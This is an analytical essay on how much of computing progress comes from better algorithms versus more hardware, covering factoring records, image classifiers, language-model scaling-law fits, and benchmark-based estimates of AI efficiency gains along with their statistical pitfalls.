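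As a rough calculation, suppose the factoring record rose from 110 to 220 digits in 20 years while the computation used grew about 10,000-fold. If processors improved by 32% a year, the rate Sherry and Thompson measured, they account for a factor of about 260, and more machines and longer runs account for the remaining factor of 40. With the quadratic sieve throughout, the work would have grown about 140 million-fold, so better methods apparently saved a factor of 14,000. But by the running-time formulas, the number field sieve accounts for a factor of only about 70 at 220 digits. The rest is better programming, error in the formulas or error in the recorded times. If the reference algorithm were trial division instead of the quadratic sieve, the calculated saving would be a meaningless factor of 10⁵¹.

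The factoring records of 2026 are just as hard to divide between algorithms and hardware. A team factored RSA-250 in 2020, after months of work on thousands of computers. Nobody factored another RSA number until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of RSA-260. Hall's *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* quotes an estimate by Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, that RSA-260 would take about three times as much computation as RSA-250.

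Later that month, Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, announced that a 270-digit number had been factored with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. By the formula, this number was about six times as hard to factor as RSA-250. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". The method was the same, but the gain needed both newer chips and a rewritten program. Over the six and a half years, the record grew by an average of about 3 digits a year, with a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

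### Physics simulation

For simulation, Grace relied on a 2004 report in favor of more spending on the field. In its chart of fusion-energy simulations, software improvements contributed about as much as hardware. Another example is spin systems, grids of tiny magnets that physicists use to study how materials change state. From 1970 to 1995, faster computers sped up these simulations 1,000-fold, and better algorithms sped them up a further 10 million-fold.

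- hardware: 1,000^(1/25) ≈ 1.32, or 32% a year
- algorithms: 10,000,000^(1/25) ≈ 1.91, or 91% a year

Early simulations changed one magnet at a time, while some later algorithms flip whole groups at once. Grace suspected that the report used examples chosen to display progress, so these figures are better evidence of how much algorithms can improve than of how much they typically do.

### The case for computing power

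Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, seem to contradict Grace. They collected past results in five fields and fitted a line to each:

- performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the improvement that comes with a tenfold increase in computing power. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

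| Field | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Share explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The share falls as low as 73% for forecasts up to seven days ahead. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for at least half of the improvement in these fields, and that steady gains require exponential growth in computing power.

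Some of the data are thin. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing power used, and two of those describe versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. Three of the four oil companies chosen for study were dropped because their data were missing or implausible. The BP figure describes success rates after removing a downward trend, since drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

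A high R² is compatible with a large contribution from algorithms. Suppose that faster computers add 25 Elo points a year and better algorithms add another 25, while computing power doubles every two years. A graph of rating against the logarithm of computing power is then a straight line with an R² of 100%. Its slope is 100 points per doubling, but only 50 of those points come from the faster computers. The other 50 come from algorithms that improved over the same two years.

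Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that their estimate includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness" the extra computing power. For chess, they also measure computing power in positions examined per second, so code that searches faster on the same chip counts as more computing power.

Their chess data fit Grace's range. From 1957 to 2019, computing power grew about 100 million-fold, or 26.6 doublings, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, about 2,300 in total. At 60 points per doubling, computing power explains about 1,600 of these points, or 68%. The remaining 32% is nearly half as large as computing power's share, which is close to the bottom of Grace's range. If each doubling added fewer points, algorithms would account for more of the gain.

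The studies also count different things as hardware. Grace mostly subtracts the normal improvement in computers, while Thompson and colleagues include the effect of buying more of them. For example, AlphaGo's hardware factor of 7,500 over Deep Blue combines chips about 100 times better with about 75 times as many processors.

Thompson and colleagues support a causal reading by pointing to experiments in these fields, such as weather forecasters running a model for longer to see whether its predictions improve. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much of the past gains came from computing and how much from algorithms. Some methods were also useless until computers could run them. Oil companies lacked the computing power to model the ground in three dimensions in the late 1970s, but had enough by 1982. Much of the progress would not have happened without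 faster machines, even where a new algorithm was essential to it. A test like Hippke's is a more reliable way to measure how much computation an algorithm saves than a regression on past results.

### Where ratings and records mislead

Elo points, Go stones and digits are convenient units, but they don't measure usefulness. Chess engines have been far better than any human for years, so another 100 points matters little to someone who wants a strong opponent. Adding ten digits to the factoring record doesn't break RSA keys of the standard 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that such a key is 35 billion times harder to factor than the 896-bit record. The unit also determines whether progress appears to speed up or slow down, and Grace notes that progress that slows by one measure always accelerates by some other.

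Fields with good records aren't a random sample either. In the online discussion of Grace's report, one reply says the areas covered were probably those where data were easiest to get, "so as to start under the streetlight". Another mentions verifiable computation, a way to check that a remote computer did its work correctly, where a presentation had reported an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years. Judging progress from areas that attract attention because they improved quickly makes it look faster than it is.

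Selection can also make progress look too smooth. One reader argued, in reply to Christiano's post, that chess has a long, consistent record because no single breakthrough solved it. This is a fair objection to treating Grace's smooth curves as a general rule. Grace recommended giving more weight to competitions and to problems that people had chosen before they knew the results, which reduces the first bias but not this one.

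A better method may also not appear in the record. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, AI agents working with cryptographers found a cheaper way to factor keys of that size. The factoring record will not reflect this until someone pays for a full attack and announces the result.

People who find a method may have good reasons to hide it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore can't tell which problem became easier or by how much. If someone else later publishes the same methods, the public record will show the gain later than it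 happened.

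## Training compute needed for a fixed result in vision, games and language

Researchers fix a score and compare the training compute that different methods need to reach it. They need a target score because an image classifier gets some answers wrong however long it trains, whereas anyone can check a factoring record by multiplying the factors together.

Researchers can compare the training compute needed for a fixed result over time by retraining old models or by fitting a formula to published results. The studies that established these two approaches date from 2020 to 2024, and several of their numbers have changed since.

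### Retraining image classifiers to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, set the target at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the score that their copy of AlexNet reached. A guess counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. They trained later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each had used by the time it matched AlexNet:

- training compute = operations per image × images per pass × number of passes

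A pass is one trip through all the training pictures. The table shows the savings relative to AlexNet.

| Design | Total saving | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 22× | 2.0× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 4.5× | 5.5× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 3.8× | 5.5× |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 8.2× | 1.35× |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 11× | 0.38× |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed only an eleventh of the passes. ShuffleNet saved more by reducing the compute per pass, largely because it left out many of the connections inside the network. Shrinking ResNet-50, a larger network, to suit AlexNet's modest target also cut compute 2.1-fold. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations, so they could not determine how much each invention contributed to the 44-fold gain.

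The measured saving depends partly on how the models were trained. AlexNet had already reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the saving would have been 30-fold, which over seven years lengthens the halving time only from about 15 months to 17. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) has a larger effect. It falls as training goes on, and the researchers smoothed this decline for every design except AlexNet. This often raised the measured saving by a factor of 2 to 4. The smoothing was reasonable, because developers tune a model for its final score and not for how soon it passes an older one. But if it accounts for a factor of 4, the halving time without it would be about 24 months instead of 15.

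Hernandez and Brown's figure probably understates progress because it starts from AlexNet, which was itself a breakthrough, and leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They suggest that this omitted gain is often larger than the measured one. For example, they guess that DQN, an earlier game-playing method, might have needed 1,000 times as much compute or more to play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo. Naive first algorithms had the opposite effect in Sherry and Thompson's survey, making progress look too fast.

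### Translation and games

The same calculation gives much faster rates of improvement for some other tasks. The Transformer is the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and Seq2Seq and GNMT are earlier translation systems. Dota 2 is a team video game that OpenAI's program OpenAI Five learned to play.

| Task | Older and newer system | Saving | Period | Halving time | Yearly factor |
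|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, at ResNet-50's level | ResNet, EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months | 1.6× |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months | 4× |
| Translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months | 8× |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, its retrained version | 5× | 2 months | 25 days | 25,000× |

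The yearly factors are calculated from the halving times that Hernandez and Brown report. The first row is slightly inconsistent, since a 10-fold saving over four years would mean a halving time of about 14 months, not 17. The last row shows why a short period is a bad basis for a yearly rate, because the 25,000-fold yearly factor for Dota is extrapolated from a single improvement that one team made to its own system. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota figures come from single research groups and aren't comparable to the progress of a whole field. The translation figures cover a longer period, but both end with one of the most successful inventions in AI, so they overstate the usual pace.

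Progress in games can also be measured by how much experience a program needs to reach a given score. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Measuring progress in deep reinforcement learning sample efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used past training curves to track the experience needed on Atari games and two sets of simulated physical tasks. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, it halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score. That is a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.6, so even closely related AI tasks progress at quite different speeds.

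A program that learns from less experience doesn't necessarily use less compute. Some of the improvement came from programs that learn to predict how the game will respond and can practise on their own predictions. These programs need fewer real moves but may do more computation for each one. Dorner's rates are therefore not directly comparable with the halving times for training compute.

### Fitting a formula to published results

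Retraining works only if someone can afford to train every model again. It also can't convert every kind of improvement into an equivalent amount of compute. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, keeping its size but modernising its training. According to Ho and colleagues, this cut its errors by 60%. Converting that gain into compute requires a scaling law to estimate how far the old network's errors would have fallen with more compute.

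Erdil and Besiroglu took this approach for image classification. They estimated a halving time of 9 months, much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown reported, but their interval of 4 to 25 months includes the older figure. The later study therefore didn't refute the earlier one, and its wide interval shows that the published results couldn't determine the halving time precisely.

Erdil and Besiroglu also used Shapley values to estimate how much of the improvement in accuracy came from each source. A factor's contribution depends on which change comes first, so this method from game theory averages its contribution over all possible orders. In the SAT experiment by Fichte and colleagues, new solvers added 37 solved problems on the old computer and 74 on the new one, out of a total gain of 111. The solvers' Shapley value is the average, 55.5, or half of the total. For image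 classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. Most of the algorithmic gain reduced the need for compute, with little effect on the need for data.

### How the language estimate works

Ho and colleagues extended the method to language models. They collected over 400 models and had all the information they needed for about 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They used no more than three models from each paper, so that a few papers wouldn't dominate the results. The test was to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in Wikipedia articles or a text collection called Penn Treebank.

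The score on this test is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If p is always 5%, the loss is about 3. Papers usually report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. In this example it is 20, meaning that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 words.

The starting point is a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

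- L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the amount of training text. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a network of limited size and a limited amount of text. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

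- effective parameters = N × e^(g_N × t)
- effective data = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. If developers train two models with equal N and D, the later one gets a lower loss, and the formula treats it as if it had more parameters and data. The fit doesn't produce the growth rates g_N and g_D directly. It gives the exponents α and β and a second pair of numbers for how fast each term falls per year when N and D stay the same. Dividing the second by the first gives the growth rates:

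| | Exponent | Fall per year | Growth rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.06 | 11.8 years |
| Data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| Compute | | | 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 | 8.7 months |

The growth rates can be added because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so saving a given percentage of either N or D saves the same percentage of compute. The halving time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so 0.693/0.96 gives 0.72 years, or about 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of 100 fits, each to a random resample of the models. The middle 95% of those fits gave halving times of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

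This calculation divides one small, uncertain number by another. The interval for the data exponent alone is 0.023 to 0.062. If the fall per year stayed at 0.036, the halving time for data would be anywhere from 5.3 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the rest. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out scores. It has no floor E, because they could not estimate one reliably from the data. The ten versions that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

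#### The share of compute and of the Transformer

Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, while the compute developers used grew about a million-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. Measured in doublings, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth and algorithms for 42%.

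Algorithms account for only 5–40% of the improvement in scores, according to a Shapley calculation, which divides up that improvement. Their share falls over time. It is 33% between a 2012 recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, and a 2018 Transformer, but 7% between that Transformer and GPT-3. The fit shows no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018, so the most likely reason is that developers started to spend far more on compute.

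The Transformer's contribution enters the formula as a constant that multiplies the loss of every Transformer. The fitted constant lowers the loss by 4.6%. That is a substantial gain in this fit, where doubling the parameters lowers the parameter term by only 5.3% and doubling the data lowers the data term by only 2.0%. Doing both takes four times the compute and lowers the loss by between 2.0% and 5.3%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a 4.6% reduction is equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

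- share of all algorithmic gains = log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 20%
- equivalent time = log₂ 7.2 × 8.4 months ≈ 24 months

This is far below the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found for translation. Their figure also includes three years of other improvements between Seq2Seq and the Transformer, whereas Ho and colleagues compare Transformers with other designs of the same date. Ho and colleagues also did not control for the Transformer's advantage with long passages, and most of the texts in their tests were probably too short to show it.

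### How much the result depends on their choices

Later in 2024, Ho and colleagues published a revised version at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had rechecked the data, corrected some errors, and changed how they combined different versions of the formula. All intervals in this table are 95%.

| | March 2024 | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
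| Halving time, several formulas combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Gain from the Transformer | 7.2× | 9.6× |
| Gain from the Chinchilla law | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |

The last row shows the gain from dividing compute between a larger network and more text according to the Chinchilla law. The revised estimate is still about 8 months, but its uncertainty range is wider. A halving time of 24.6 months means an improvement of 1.4× a year, and one of 0.9 months means over 10,000× a year, which Ho and colleagues find hard to believe. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Many readers still use the older, narrower range. In October 2026, for example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* used 8.4 months with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

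Even the definition of training data makes a large difference. Developers often train on the same text several times, and some older papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. Ho and colleagues count each text once in their main estimate, but they also tried other definitions:

| What counts as data | Median halving time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each text once (main estimate) | 6.1 months | 2.6 to 14.8 |
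| Every pass in full | 3.0 months | 0.9 to 22.0 |
| Every pass, assuming one pass if unknown | 1.7 months | −7.3 to 20.2 |
| Repeats count for less | 3.4 months | 0.9 to 10.9 |
| Repeats count for less, assuming one pass if unknown | 5.8 months | 2.4 to 16.4 |

A negative halving time means that methods became less efficient. Counting every pass over a text in full is the least sensible option, since a model learns little from the hundredth pass. But giving repeats less weight is at least as reasonable as counting each text once, and it yields a halving time of 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending only on how one fills in missing information.

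A simpler check, which needs no formula, compares the training compute of models that reached about the same loss in different years. In the revised paper, this gives halving times of 11.7 months at the level of the model Megatron-LM and 16.6 months at the level of another model, ALiBi. Both are above the 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months around the main estimate of 6.1 months. Each is based on only a handful of models, so they don't overturn the main estimate, but they suggest that the true rate may be in the slower part of the range.

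The scores are not fully comparable either, because they depend partly on the training text. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data, without increasing its total size, cut perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by around 10%, so this change alone was equivalent to more than three years of progress. When they repeated the fit using only models trained on the benchmark's own training text, the halving time was 5.7 months, close to the main result. This suggests that differences in training text did not distort the main result much. The fit still can't separate better training text from better algorithms, so its rate of software progress includes both.

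### Do better methods and bigger budgets come together?

New methods and larger training runs arrived over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues acknowledged this in the first version of their paper. This overlap widens the interval but does not by itself raise or lower the estimate.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more serious problem. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, so that in 2025 a university group would be as efficient as Anthropic. In reality some are ahead, and a developer's methods affect how much compute or data it decides to use. In a simplified version with data only, the true relationship is:

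- ln L = ln B − β × ln D − (fall per year) × t − β × ε

Here ε is how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for that date. The data don't measure ε, so its effect ends up in other parts of the fit.

If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, some of the reduction in loss from their methods may be attributed to data. The fitted β is then too high, and algorithmic progress appears slower than it is. The bias can also go the other way. A developer with better methods may need only a modest training run to release the leading model, while a rival uses far more data to make up for worse methods. Data then appears less useful than it is, and algorithmic progress appears faster.

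Whitfill simulated both cases with the study's real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, but the simulation shows that a moderate correlation can change the estimate severalfold.

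In experiments that change only the amount of data, β is about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.04 in the study's fit. Whitfill suggests, as a first guess, that the study may overstate progress by a factor of nine. Dividing 0.036 by 0.37 gives a growth rate of about 0.10 a year, so the data needed would halve every seven years instead of every nine months.

The ninefold correction is probably too large. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the difference in exponents and thought it came from the range of their data. Most of their models used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and in much of that range their fitted curve has a slope similar to the Chinchilla law's.

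The missing floor E is another possible explanation. The experimental exponent describes how fast the loss falls towards the floor, while the study's exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls, which is always slower. If this is the cause, it shrinks the yearly effect and the effect of data by about the same proportion, so the halving time, which depends on their ratio, would hardly change. Ho and colleagues doubted this explanation because their exponents stayed about the same when they added a floor. The revised version of that test doesn't rule it out, however, because the fitted floor for the main Wikipedia benchmark was zero, which is implausible for real text.

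These points mean that nobody knows the size of the bias Whitfill describes, but they don't remove it. Whitfill would prefer to solve the problem by running experiments. Another solution is to find something that changed developers' compute without affecting their methods, which a delayed delivery of chips might do.

Replying in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Anson Ho, the study's first author, agreed that the assumption of equal methods is "clearly false" and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho still thinks that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, partly because other approaches, including newer estimates from benchmark scores, give similar rates. Most of those approaches also rely on published models and may share the same bias, so they provide weaker support than they seem to. Ho's best guess for software progress, including training after the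 main run, is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

Whitfill also found an error in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, the error made little difference to the numbers, and the wider interval came from the updated data. Epoch AI now quotes the study's result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. The conference abstract gives the same range as a halving time of 2 to 22 months, but calls it a 90% interval.

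### Data or parameters, and one shift for every scale

In the March 2024 fit, nearly all of the progress came from using data more efficiently, but this result isn't reliable. The interval for the yearly fall in the parameter term runs from −0.058 to 0.032, and the one for data from −0.002 to 0.080, so neither is clearly different from zero. When one is high in a resampled fit, the other tends to be low, and only their combined effect is fairly stable. A reliable split would be useful because a developer who is running out of text needs different inventions from one who is short of chips.

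Ho confirms in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters instead. Ho considers the split weak evidence that better data drove the progress. The overall rate for compute was much more stable under such changes, so the objection affects the explanation of the gain more than the estimate of its size.

The remaining objection is that the formula gives every model of a certain date the same percentage savings in parameters and data, whether it was trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP or 10²⁴. Ho and colleagues knew that this was doubtful. Older recurrent networks can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales. They also calculated in March 2024 that the Chinchilla law reduced the training compute needed 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 but 4-fold for one the size of Google's PaLM, which used far more compute.

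Ho and colleagues also tried three formulas in which the exponents could differ between model designs or change over time, so that a new method could save more compute at larger scales. These predicted the scores almost as well as the preferred formula, accounting for 88–91% of the variation compared with 91%. It is therefore impossible to tell from the published results whether progress shifted the whole curve or made it steeper. In 2026, Ho accepted that statistical estimates of this kind tend to assume the slope doesn't change, and that later training experiments suggest changes in slope explain much of the measured gain.

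Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data with a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. They warn that the 22,000-fold figure doesn't show that a tiny model trained with all the modern methods could match a much larger old one. If many of the savings appear only in large training runs, a developer with a small budget has gained far less from the past decade of research than an average halving time of 8 months suggests.

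## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices of recent AI models

The 2024 study of language models used data up to 2023 and measured how well a model predicts the next word. Developers now do much of their training after the next-word prediction stage, when they teach a model to follow instructions, reason through problems and write working code. Little of this makes the model better at predicting Wikipedia articles, so later studies use benchmark scores, usually the share of questions or tasks that a model gets right.

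Benchmark scores reflect post-training (everything developers do after the main training run), distillation from stronger models, and tuning to the tests. Tuning to the tests means training models on the kinds of question that benchmarks contain, which may raise their scores without making them any better at other work. Post-training makes models more useful, but it is hard to express as a saving in compute, so *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* treats several post-training techniques separately from efficiency gains.

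### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for comparing models for only a year or two. OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far better. Nearly all recent models would get top marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got round this by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

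- score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and one unit below scores 12%. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

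On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A single number can't capture some differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photo was taken. Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Our latest work*, the index switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian model with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

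Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks they report. Among benchmarks from 2024 or later, they compared 9 on which a major developer had published a score with 10 on which none had. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps that large, so the difference was not statistically significant, though a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a real effect. By the slope used below, 0.12 units corresponds to a twofold difference in training compute. An error of that size would make a comparison of two models released a few months apart unreliable, but would matter much less for a trend over several years.

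Other evidence also suggests that scores depend on what developers train their models to do. Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a second analysis, it traced the acceleration mainly to programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test with unusual restrictions that recent training had not focused on, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A rate measured mostly on mathematics and code probably overstates progress in other areas.

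### Three methods, three rates

To convert capability into compute, Ho and colleagues needed the slope k, the gain in capability when a developer uses more compute and changes nothing else. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Models within a generation use the same methods and differ mainly in size.

| Models used for the slope | Slope k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
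|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A lower slope means that compute explains less of the observed improvement, so the formula attributes more to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why the slope for Llama 3.1 is so low. The main estimate of 6× a year uses the average slope, so it depends on twelve models from one company.

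The second method fits capability to compute and release date for all the models together. It gives 20× a year, with a narrower interval of 7× to 40×, but it is less reliable because, as in the 2024 study, the effects of better algorithms are hard to separate from those of more compute. Estimating the slope from all the models without accounting for release date gives only 2.7× a year, with an interval of 1.1× to 6.5×. This is too low because the slope then includes some of the benefit of better algorithms.

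The third method takes a narrow band of capability, such as 1.4 to 1.7, and tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that band by each date, without using a slope. Across ten overlapping bands, the compute needed falls by a median of about 10× a year, but single bands range from 2× to 400×. Ho and colleagues put this method in an appendix because the trend for each band depends on so few models.

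### Lines through the most efficient models

Aaron Scher of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this third method the main one in December 2025. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released from March 2023 to September 2025. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 40.
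2. Find the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
3. Fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Its slope gives the yearly fall.
4. Repeat for scores from 5 to 60, in steps of 5.

The median fall is 16× a year. An average of the logarithms, weighted by how much Scher trusted each line, gives 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. The lines range from 2× a year at a score of 50 to 30,000× at a score of 45. The median is the better summary because the line at 45 alone raises the weighted average from about 25× to 57×.

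Two models in the *Rosetta Stone* paper show how such rates arise. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used around a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4.

- yearly factor = 5^(12/1) ≈ 244 million

If GPT-5 had come out a year after Grok 4 instead of a month, the same saving in training compute would have implied progress of 5× a year. The saving arose because OpenAI and xAI had made different choices, and xAI's took far more compute, not because OpenAI made a year's worth of discoveries in a month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's modest training compute to OpenAI's decision to expand post-training on a smaller model.

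Scher's line at 45 has a similar problem. It starts with Grok 3, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched about a week later with much less compute. Even without Grok 3, the line falls by more than 3,000× a year, because the remaining models all came out within a few months of each other. Removing both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model from the whole analysis lowers the weighted figure to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.

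Errors in the compute estimates also push the result up. If someone underestimates a model's compute tenfold, that model will probably set a record and make the trend line fall faster, whereas a model with compute overestimated tenfold usually sets no record and doesn't affect the line. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a few models had wrong compute estimates, which Scher then corrected.

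After taking other studies into account, Scher guessed an overall rate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. This wide range is fair given how much the estimates differ.

Scher also checked the trend on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by about 46× a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it produced 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the index's questions, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimated that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model, about 11 times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

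### How much did reasoning models add?

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI trained it by trial and error to work through a problem in many steps before answering. In Epoch AI's newsletter in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra compute would have given the same improvement without this training.

One estimate of the gain from reasoning training uses a curve of benchmark score against training compute, fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. It takes the compute at which a model without reasoning training would have matched o1 and divides it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across mathematics and science benchmarks, and for a similar pair of Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1× to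 100× and centred on 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

Part of that gain comes from longer answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and found that training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about 3 to the total gain of 10×. Extended thinking also made the output 10 to 20 times longer. Studies that count only training compute leave out the compute used to generate this extra output.

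These estimates depend on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from, and the fitted curve ignores other improvements made in the same period. The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores improved little on tests of creative writing or of identifying where a photo was taken.

The one-time 10× gain from this invention would multiply the yearly rate of progress measured in a two-year study by √10, or about 3.2. It could therefore account for some of the difference between the rate of 3× a year for data up to 2023 and 16× a year for data up to 2025. If so, the faster rate will continue only if developers keep finding inventions that give similar gains.

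### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The yearly fall in compute measures how much easier it becomes for others to reach a capability that already exists, which Scher calls catch-up progress. Scher's 20× estimate covers only this kind of progress. Forecasters often want to know how much better the best model would become if its developer had better methods but no more compute, which Scher calls progress at the frontier.

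With distillation, the compute saved at a given capability can't be used to calculate the capability gained at a given compute, or vice versa. That calculation works when a better method shifts the whole line of capability against compute. DistilBERT, a small language model, was trained on the outputs of Google's BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a saving of about 33-fold.

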